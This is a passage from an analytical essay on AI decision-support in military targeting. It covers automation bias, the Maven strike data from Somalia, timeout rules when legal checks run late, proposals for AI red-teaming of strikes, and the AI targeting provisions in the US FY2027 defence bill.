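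Their own experiment gives some reason for optimism about soldiers. They asked 236 West Point cadets to identify a military target, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The cadets, perhaps because of their training, were less prone to automation bias than 702 similar civilians from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). But the cadets were students answering a voluntary survey for a little course credit, and an officer ten hours into a shift might do worse. The experiment also didn't compare hurried people with unhurried ones.

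A very accurate check may also make people less careful. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more of these errors when software is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. If a legality check is right 99 times in 100 and a lawyer handles 40 files a day, the lawyer will encounter a mistake about once every two and a half days. It is hard to stay alert through the 99 files that need no correction.

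The effort required to disagree with the machine also affects the review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when fixing it took extra work. An army that lets an officer accept a verdict with one click but requires a written explanation to reject it therefore encourages acceptance, especially when the officer is busy.

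Hurried staff can also ask the machine only for evidence that supports their suspicion. Andrew Moore, CENTCOM's first AI adviser, imagines someone who suspects a house because a black pickup is parked nearby and asks an AI system for supporting evidence. The system might return 15,000 apparently supporting items within seconds, and the house could still be the wrong target. The example comes from a Persian-language article by the Young Journalists Club, an Iranian state-run outlet with an obvious interest in American mistakes, but the reasoning is sound. Many of the items could repeat the same original report, and the user never asked for evidence against the suspicion. The analysts in Kabul made the same mistake over eight hours without AI.

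AI has reportedly misled American analysts in at least one operation. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that US forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. It isn't clear that time pressure contributed to the error.

The journalist Yuval Abraham made the best-known claim about hurried approvals in April 2024, when he reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that some Israeli soldiers spent only about 20 seconds validating a target in Gaza. The Israeli military says that human analysts make the final decision and that their decisions comply with the law of armed conflict. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. Dorsey and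 Bo are more critical. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), they argue that AI decision-support systems can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement.

The 20-second figure should therefore count as an allegation. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the case is still troubling, but for a different reason. A commander who lowers the required confidence in advance saves a great deal of time on every later target, without any operator having to rush or defer to anything.

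### Where the saved time goes

Suppose a lawyer works ten hours a day and spends an hour on each file: 50 minutes collecting the documents and ten thinking about the law. New software cuts the collecting to five minutes. The lawyer could still review ten files a day and think about each for 55 minutes, or review 40 and think about each for ten minutes, as before.

If a lawyer goes from reviewing 10 files a day to 40 and still wrongly approves 2% of them, mistakes will rise from an average of one every five days to almost one a day. Faster review can therefore increase total harm even if the quality of each check stays the same.

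Commanders have said fairly openly that they want more strikes. General Michael Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor at CENTCOM, said that a limited ability to collect and analyse data had slowed operations in Afghanistan. In remarks reported by Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, he said his command had built a system to strike over a thousand targets dynamically every 24 hours, "with the capacity to do even more". He presented the extra capacity as the achievement. Because he was praising the system, his remarks are better evidence that commanders want more strikes than a critic's would be.

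Israel's war in Gaza may be another example. According to an adviser at the Center for Civilians in Conflict who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a *Washington Post* investigation found that Israeli forces used AI to generate new targets and keep up the pace of strikes after exhausting a list compiled over years. The military also reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept for each senior Hamas operative from one to 15. Under the old limit, reviewers might have refused some of the new targets.

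The tempo in Iran fits the same pattern. According to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, found that the United States and Israel said they had hit more targets in the first 100 hours than the US-led coalition hit in its first six months against the Islamic State. But planners had prepared many of the Iranian targets long before, and a large air force can sustain a high tempo without AI.

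These sources show that strikes increased, or that commanders wanted them to, but not how long legal reviews took before and after the software arrived. It is reasonable to infer that reviewers gained little time, since none of these commanders cites extra time per target as a benefit, but the sources don't confirm it.

### Choosing the faster label

The alleged mislabelling of offensive strikes as self-defence, which *The New York Times* reported, is the clearest example of people avoiding a slow procedure. Nobody has published a count of mislabelled strikes.

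Investigators could check strike records for signs that teams label strikes as self-defence to get faster approval. Suppose the approval time for ordinary dynamic strikes rises from 20 minutes to two hours, and the share of strikes labelled self-defence then doubles. If attacks on troops stayed level, teams were probably relabelling ordinary strikes, but if attacks also doubled, the new labels may have been accurate. Investigators would also need to know where the threatened troops were, because a team that wants quick approval can describe a distant car as a threat.

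A self-defence label permits a quick strike but doesn't require one. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, now a retired brigadier general, was leading two F-16s above an Army convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from four directions. By his account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the rules allowed him to drop 500-pound bombs on the buildings the shots came from. He and his wingman held back because the buildings were in a town. No vehicles were exploding and nobody was being killed, so they could wait, and a gunship destroyed the firing positions 15 minutes later. The wait would have been much harder to justify if the convoy had been losing people.

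Governments can also change a label openly. In 2017 the Trump administration declared large parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, US forces could then attack anyone they judged to be a member of al-Shabaab, whereas previously a target also had to pose a threat to the United States. Fewer agencies had to vet an attack beforehand, though the law of armed conflict still applied in full.

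Software would not remove the incentive to claim self-defence. If selecting "self-defence" from a menu switches off half the checks, the program will apply the lighter review to honest and dishonest requests alike. The option would be harder to abuse if the officer requesting the strike had to enter who was under attack, where they were and when the attack began. Someone could then check those answers against the radio log after the strike.

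### What the Pentagon asks of its lawyers

On 11 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review of the military's legal offices. The Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026) gave each service 45 days to report on how it divides work between judge advocates and civilian lawyers. The services had to plan to complete any changes by 11 September.

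Stars and Stripes reported that Hegseth, in a statement separate from the memorandum, complained that legal offices had grown bloated and had pulled judge advocates away from advising commanders in places "where seconds and minutes count". The memorandum does not contain that phrase or any request that lawyers review strikes faster or check less.

In principle, the memorandum could strengthen the review of strikes. It leaves the law of armed conflict with judge advocates and recommends giving work such as property, patents and most contracts to civilians. If the judge advocates in a legal office spend half their time on work that civilians could do, handing over that work would double the hours available for operations. Any changes must preserve the judge advocates' legal independence. The memorandum also makes it possible for the top uniformed lawyer in each service to hold three-star rank.

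The result depends on where those hours go. Hegseth has also approved judge advocates to work as immigration judges and in federal prosecutors' offices. If five of the ten lawyers left for such jobs, the office would have no more time for targeting than before.

Critics worry more about what kind of lawyer will stay. Hegseth had already dismissed the top judge advocate of each service. Keith Scherer, a former Air Force judge advocate, told Stars and Stripes that the review would attract the kind of person who is a "warrior first and a lawyer second". Frank Rosenblatt, head of the National Institute of Military Justice, agreed that some legal work had probably become bloated but wanted Congress to oversee reform in public. He feared that a few people Hegseth trusted would decide everything.

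The September deadline has passed, but the services do not seem to have published their reports or final plans. So it is unclear whether commanders now get more legal advice, faster advice or simply more agreeable advice. The dismissals could discourage lawyers from objecting to strikes, but nobody has shown that they have.

The evidence of reduced review is stronger for the specialists in civilian harm, whose numbers were cut deeply at CENTCOM and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. An unnamed defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the administration wanted to close the centre altogether but needed Congress to change the law first. But even a full team might have missed the error in Minab if it had worked from the same outdated record with no more time.

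The department wants AI to do more. Its January 2026 strategy includes Agent Network, a project to develop AI for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, according to the Young Journalists Club. The outlet also cites an October report from the US Government Accountability Office, which found that only three of ten authorised posts for responsible AI in the department's digital and AI office were filled in February. The strategy sets out plans, so it does not show that the systems work or have been used without supervision. The empty posts suggest that the department was developing AI faster than it was hiring people to oversee it.

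A commander can also make a review less thorough by changing the software's settings. Palantir has a tool that searches a circle around a target for schools, hospitals and homes. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that users choose the radius, most of the data to search and how many times to run the check. Cutting the radius from 500 metres to 200 reduces the area searched to about a sixth. That may be right for a small bomb, but it would also be an easy way to get fewer warnings.

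Investigations influence later reviews by showing staff what the institution will tolerate. The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* reports that the inquiry into the El Buur strike blamed hurry and inexperience, but found that the strike complied with the rules of engagement and exonerated the team. An honest mistake isn't necessarily a crime, but a team that reads this finding has little reason to slow down.

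### The case for speed

Much of the work that AI speeds up involves no legal judgement. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff used to work across eight or nine systems and move target detections between them by hand. Retyping coordinates does not make civilians safer, and it can introduce errors. Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". If the software does only the copying and people use the time saved to think, the review should improve.

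Delay can also lead to deaths. David Deptula, who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, asks how many people died because US forces passed up a chance to kill Mullah Omar. He blames rules that required the head of CENTCOM to approve every bomb dropped in Afghanistan. His example supports letting more officers approve strikes, but faster software would not have changed whose approval was required.

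Deptula's argument is stronger for a possible war with China, in which he expects thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that tools built to protect civilians in counter-insurgency would not apply to an invasion fleet crossing the Taiwan Strait. A warship far from civilians needs much less checking than a house in Raqqa. But his other examples include severing communications in China, where cables, bridges and power stations may serve cities as well as the army. A defence official told the magazine that relying on speed means "a much higher risk for civilians", and that jamming could cause weapons aimed at military targets to hit civilian ones.

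The promise that a person decides also offers only limited reassurance. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to ensure control. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, as Lyngaas notes, leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. An officer who studies a file for ten minutes and one who clicks "accept" after a glance have both made a human decision. The case for speed is convincing where commanders can show that the officer had time to read the file.

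### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars has tried to find out what happened to civilians when the US military began using AI in targeting. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) compared alleged US strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when the military introduced Maven's image-recognition software at an airbase there. He also published the analysis in The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The table uses figures from Bot Mutiny's summary of the Intercept article, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The row for deaths per strike is calculated from those figures.

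| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

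The rise in the rate may be due to chance. If civilians came to harm in 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 31 of the 153 later ones, a gap at least this large would appear roughly a quarter of the time even if the risk had not changed.

The Trump administration had also loosened the rules on strikes in Somalia a few months before Maven arrived. Strikes had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be safe. Lower-ranking officers could now approve attacks, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the available data make it nearly impossible to establish AI's role.

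The counts are uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several forces have bombed Somalia, so a broad count of suspected US strikes may include strikes by others. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page from 2025, put the minimum for the whole campaign since 2007 at 91 civilian deaths, counting only those with fair reporting or US confirmation. The deaths in the new analysis's two periods add up to 104, so it must use wider criteria or newer evidence. The archived page lists only five deaths that US forces had confirmed, far too few to make any comparison using the Pentagon's own count.

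It is also not public which of the 153 strikes used Maven. Manson reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the military first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars. His comment suggests that control was looser in general, which could have harmed civilians with or without AI.

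A strike in Syria shows more directly how the software could add to the number of decisions. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, most American surveillance was on his compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A passenger named Barakat lost an arm, and his two friends died. He said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven had apparently detected a real vehicle, but someone still had to find out, during the raid, who was in it.

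The Intercept article contains no Pentagon response. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but Bot Mutiny relays no supporting figures from the company. Shabibi is justified in saying there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia. That doesn't show that it increased harm, since deaths per strike might have risen even further under the looser rules without the software. Researchers would need to compare strikes that used AI with similar strikes that didn't, but the US may not be recording which strikes used AI, according to Newswav.

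## Can the legal work be done earlier, and what happens if the answer is late?

Staff can do much of the legal work before anyone asks to strike a target. They can settle some questions before the operation, start a check as soon as they find the target, and use slow checks only in doubtful cases. Each method saves time, but none guarantees an answer before the decision window closes. A force also needs a timeout rule, which determines what happens to an order if the check has not finished by then.

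### Settling questions before the target appears

Before an operation, lawyers and commanders can agree that certain types of target are lawful, such as the enemy's mobile missile launchers. They can also update the no-strike list and write the rules of engagement. When something that looks like a launcher appears, the staff only have to confirm what it is and find out who is near it. If a full review takes ten minutes and six of those are spent on questions that could be answered in advance, answering them early cuts the review to four minutes. This fits a five-minute window but leaves only one minute for the strike.

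An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes a hypothetical case in which an ally's AI system recommends a target. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander uses some of that time to ask whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies, a question somebody could have answered months earlier.

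The article proposes that Australia publish a matrix of procedures covering five phases of targeting, three tempos and three roles for AI. It leaves all 45 entries for the armed forces to fill in. It also drafts five questions for the legal officer, who would have six seconds for each. The staff could mostly answer two of them before the shift starts: where the system's data came from, and whether Australian rules of engagement allow this kind of strike. Two others, whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI and whether the proportionality judgement holds, depend on current facts. The last question is what the legal officer would ask with ten more seconds. It is a clever question to include because the commander can learn from the answer what nobody has checked.

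A legal approval given in advance can become wrong when facts change. Suppose lawyers clear 900 targets at an even rate over the 90 days before a war. Each day, one site in 2,000 changes in a way that would alter the answer, for example because a family moves in. When the war starts, the average approval is 45 days old and about 20 of the 900 are wrong. Comparing a new image of each site with the old one, at five minutes a site, would take ten analysts less than eight hours, but they would catch only the changes visible from above.

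Approvals could therefore expire, perhaps after months for a bunker in the desert and after an hour for a house. An expired approval has to block the strike until somebody renews it, because commanders can too easily set aside an alert, as they reportedly did before the Minab strike. Approving a type of target does not approve every strike on that type. A strike on a launcher parked in a hospital yard still needs its own proportionality judgement.

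### Starting when somebody finds the target

A legal check can start before anyone asks to strike. Suppose the software starts when a drone crew finds a truck, and the crew tracks the truck for four minutes before asking to strike it. A 100-second check finishes 140 seconds before the request and adds no delay. If the crew tracks the truck for only one minute, the check adds a 40-second delay.

The answer applies only to the facts the software had when it started. If the truck stops beside a clinic after three and a half minutes, the software has to start again and finishes 70 seconds after the request.

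Any relevant change in the last 100 seconds before the request causes some delay. If changes happen at random, once every ten minutes on average, there is a 15% chance of at least one in those 100 seconds. On a busy street averaging a change every two minutes, the chance is 57%.

Rerunning only the affected part of the review would reduce delays. The truck's load is the same after it stops beside the clinic, so the software only needs to recheck the surroundings. If that takes 20 seconds, the chance of a delay in the busy street falls to 15%. But the software has to record which facts each conclusion depends on, and somebody has to notice the change.

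Early checking also takes more computing. If a force tracks ten vehicles for every one it strikes, it runs ten checks per strike, or 1,000 seconds of computing at 100 seconds each. A data centre can handle that easily, but a field computer that runs one check at a time would take nearly 17 minutes to check all ten vehicles if they appeared together.

More worryingly, an early answer of "lawful" may make the crew surer that the truck is carrying weapons, even though the software took that claim from the crew's own description. The analysts who watched the Toyota in Kabul were too confident even without such an answer. It would be safer to show the crew which facts they still have to confirm and to withhold any verdict until somebody requests a strike.

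### A quick check for everything and a slow one for doubtful cases

Many proposals may not need a long check. Suppose a quick check takes one second and sends 10% of proposals on to a slow check that takes 120 seconds. The average time is:

*1 + (0.10 × 120) = 13 seconds*

The 13-second figure is an average of clear cases, which make up nine out of ten proposals and take one second each, and doubtful cases, which take 121 seconds each. If a target will be out of reach in a minute, a clear case is answered with 59 seconds to spare, but the answer to a doubtful case comes too late.

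The average check time does not show how many unlawful strikes get no answer in time. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 proposed strikes would be unlawful. The quick check marks 100 strikes as doubtful, including 40 of the unlawful ones, and clears the other 900, including ten that are unlawful. In a quarter of all cases, the window is shorter than the 121 seconds it takes to check a doubtful strike, so 25 doubtful strikes get no answer in time, and about ten of those are unlawful. The force could still truthfully report that its checks took 13 seconds on average and that 97.5% finished on time.

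The ten unlawful strikes that the quick check cleared also never reach the slow check. Sending 30% of proposals to the slow check would probably catch some of them, but the average time per proposal would rise to 37 seconds. Total time spent on slow checks would increase from three hours and 20 minutes to ten hours, and proposals that arrived together might have to queue.

A rule for choosing which cases get a second look can depend on how uncertain the AI output is or on how much harm the strike could do. A bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would send uncertain or anomalous AI outputs to a person for further review, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). The Cove suggests that a second officer should look at any AI-recommended strike if the expected civilian harm exceeds a set level or the recommendation came from an ally. A force should probably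 test for both uncertainty and possible harm, since an output rated as highly certain can still be wrong, and a strike that might kill 50 people deserves a second look whatever its rating.

Starting the legal checks early can remove much of the delay for doubtful cases. If the quick check runs when the crew finds the truck and the slow check starts a second later, both finish within the four minutes of tracking. The answer for a doubtful case is then late only if the crew tracks the target too briefly or the facts change.

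### Hold fire, proceed, or ask a person

When the answer is late, the order can lapse, go ahead, or pass to a person. The table shows the result of each rule for the 25 late cases in the invented example, 15 lawful and 10 unlawful.

| Timeout rule | Who bears the cost | What happens in the 25 late cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | The attacker's troops, and anyone the target goes on to harm | The force gives up 15 lawful strikes and avoids ten unlawful ones |
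| Proceed | Civilians near the target | All 25 strikes go ahead, including the ten unlawful ones |
| Pass to a person | The officer who has to decide, and whoever suffers from a mistake | The result depends on the officer and the time left |

Holding fire protects civilians near the target, but a launcher that escapes may fire on a town the next morning. Enemies could also learn to keep moving so that checks don't finish in time. If the rule often makes the force miss good targets, its officers will look for ways around the check.

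A rule that lets strikes proceed when the legality check is late makes the check optional whenever it is slow. In the example, only about 1% of the strikes that the quick check clears are unlawful, compared with 40% of the late cases. Letting the late cases go ahead doubles the number of unlawful strikes from ten to 20, assuming the slow check makes no mistakes. The rule also gives anyone who wants a strike approved a reason to request the check late. Buying too few computers would also reduce the number of strikes blocked, because more checks would finish late.

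The Cove describes a mild version of proceeding, in which a flag warns that a recommendation rests on suspect data but doesn't stop the strike. The flag requires more documentation and can trigger a review afterwards, which may improve later strikes but doesn't protect people near the current one.

Passing the order to a person works only if the handover happens before time runs out. Suppose the window is five minutes, the officer needs one minute to decide, and transmitting the order and hitting the target takes 90 seconds. The software has to hand over the case within two and a half minutes, with a list of what it has and hasn't checked. The officer gets the most doubtful cases with the least time, and will probably get the blame for any mistake. If the officer doesn't answer either, the order still has to lapse or go ahead, so this rule needs one of the other two as a fallback.

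If the review is late, holding fire is the better default outside self-defence, though an officer may still order the strike on stated grounds. The delay doesn't by itself make a strike unlawful, since the commander may have verified the target by other means. But if the commander has no other evidence, the target is still unverified when time runs out.

### Why self-defence is the hard case

In self-defence cases, holding fire may lead to the deaths of the soldiers who asked for help. If mortar fire kills or wounds one member of a platoon every three minutes on average, waiting 121 seconds adds about 0.7 expected casualties. But firing without the check shifts the risk to anyone inside the houses the enemy is firing from, as it did in Boz.

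Even when troops are under fire, the one-second check adds only 0.006 casualties at the same casualty rate, so there is little reason to skip it. One second is also enough time to search the no-strike list. The slow check can continue after the first bomb falls and may stop the next one.

Any exemption from holding fire should therefore depend on how soon the danger will arrive. A car six minutes from a US position leaves enough time to run the slow check almost three times. If armed men are 60 seconds away and the quick check gives a doubtful result, somebody has to choose between two groups of people who may die, and no timeout rule can make that choice safe. The exemption would also give staff another reason to call a strike self-defence.

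### Calling off a strike after launch

Attackers have a duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and with some weapons they can still do so after launch, which gives the check more time. A cruise missile that flies at 250 metres a second takes about 13 minutes to cover 200 kilometres. A 121-second check that starts at launch finishes when the missile has flown about 30 kilometres. The guided rocket in the counterfire example lands after about a minute, so the same check would finish too late.

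To call off a strike in flight, the force needs a working radio link, a weapon that can respond (an ordinary artillery shell can't), and somewhere harmless to send it. The order also has to arrive before the weapon is too close to turn away.

The designers also have to decide what the weapon does if it loses contact. If it diverts, an enemy can defeat it by jamming the link, but if it continues, jamming prevents the force from acting on a late warning. Suppose a force launches at all 25 late targets and plans to abort the ten unlawful strikes when the check finishes. If one abort order in ten fails to get through, on average one unlawful strike still hits. That is far fewer than ten, but the duty to verify a target applies before the attack. The ability to abort is therefore useful as a backup to a check before launch, but it doesn't justify skipping that check.

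### AI that argues against each strike

The War on the Rocks article suggests using AI as a "live red team". A red team is a group that looks for flaws in its own side's plan. The software would continuously test targeting recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. For the truck with the long tubes, it might flag that the tubes could be drainpipes, or that the drone lost sight of the truck for three minutes. The author expects this to improve on what people can do unaided, and thinks commanders would want it because a mistake could end their careers or even send them to prison.

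The author also worries about the "triage trap", in which software decides which options a commander ever sees. A program that challenges a proposed strike may not help if an earlier program has already dropped the option of waiting until the truck leaves town. People may also defer to the challenging program, for example by treating the absence of an objection as clearance.

Another doubt concerns investigations. After the Kabul strike, the inspector general could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. Nobody could do the same for a system if no one can trace how it reaches its recommendations. The author regards these problems as design requirements rather than reasons to reject the idea, and wants allied governments to agree now which judgements must stay human.

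The time needed to handle the software's objections could be a bigger problem than the author acknowledges. At 340 targets a day, the average in the war with Iran, three objections per target would come to 1,020. At two minutes each, these would take 34 staff hours a day, and staff would soon learn to dismiss most of them. The software should raise only objections that could change the decision, and each should include a fact that someone can check. It also needs different data from the system it challenges, because otherwise it will rely on the same outdated record.

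The article reports no trial, so its claim that the software improves on human review is unproven. A trial would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give the software old target files with known errors, then count how many errors it found and how many false objections it raised.

### The 2027 US defence bill

Congress is considering rules for AI in targeting as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets US defence policy. The House of Representatives and the Senate have separate versions.

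The Senate armed services committee's version comes closer to requiring a way to abort. It would require AI targeting systems to let people supervise them and intervene or end the use of force. The systems would also need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and records of the data and logic used to select targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Just Security adds that the Pentagon would have to sort systems into two risk tiers, each with a required level of human judgement, and train staff to question and override AI outputs.

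Section 1524 of the House bill would require the Pentagon to extend its directive on autonomous weapons to software that supports or materially influences decisions to use force. The text quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* covers systems that develop targets, choose weapons or recommend strikes. A machine legality review would probably count, since its purpose is to influence such decisions. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change". He said that in conventional planning many people with different expertise check one another, but that it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its decision. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, also wanted oversight, but worried that Congress would be slow to loosen the rules as the technology improved.

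The White House opposes the section. In the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026), it objects that the language is imprecise and that the degree of "human involvement" is hard to define and measure. It also argues that the section would discourage innovation and slow the fielding of systems that will save American lives. The complaint about measurement is partly right, because no number can measure how carefully an officer considered a file. But software can easily record how many seconds the file was open, how often officers rejected a recommendation, and how many checks ran out of time. Those figures would at least reveal when officers had no time to do a review.

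Just Security finds that the Senate proposals don't specify how much time people need for a review to work as a safeguard, or deal with the pace of AI-enabled operations. These gaps are serious because an officer with the power to stop a strike but only five seconds to use it would seem to satisfy a requirement that a person can intervene.

None of these provisions was law in early December 2026. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). On 14 July, a Senate motion to move towards debating the committee's version won 50 votes to 46 but needed 60. The Senate had not taken up the bill again by mid-November, when Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported that committee staff were negotiating a compromise. In late November, the committees' leaders were still working on it, according to Defense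 Daily's *Defense Watch*.

By early December the talks were nearly over, and party leaders were reportedly considering combining the bill with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. The negotiators could still drop or weaken any of the AI provisions. If no bill becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, both versions expire and the committees start over. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Senator Jack Reed, whose bill with Senator Chris Coons supplied much of the Senate's text on AI, is in line to chair the Senate committee.
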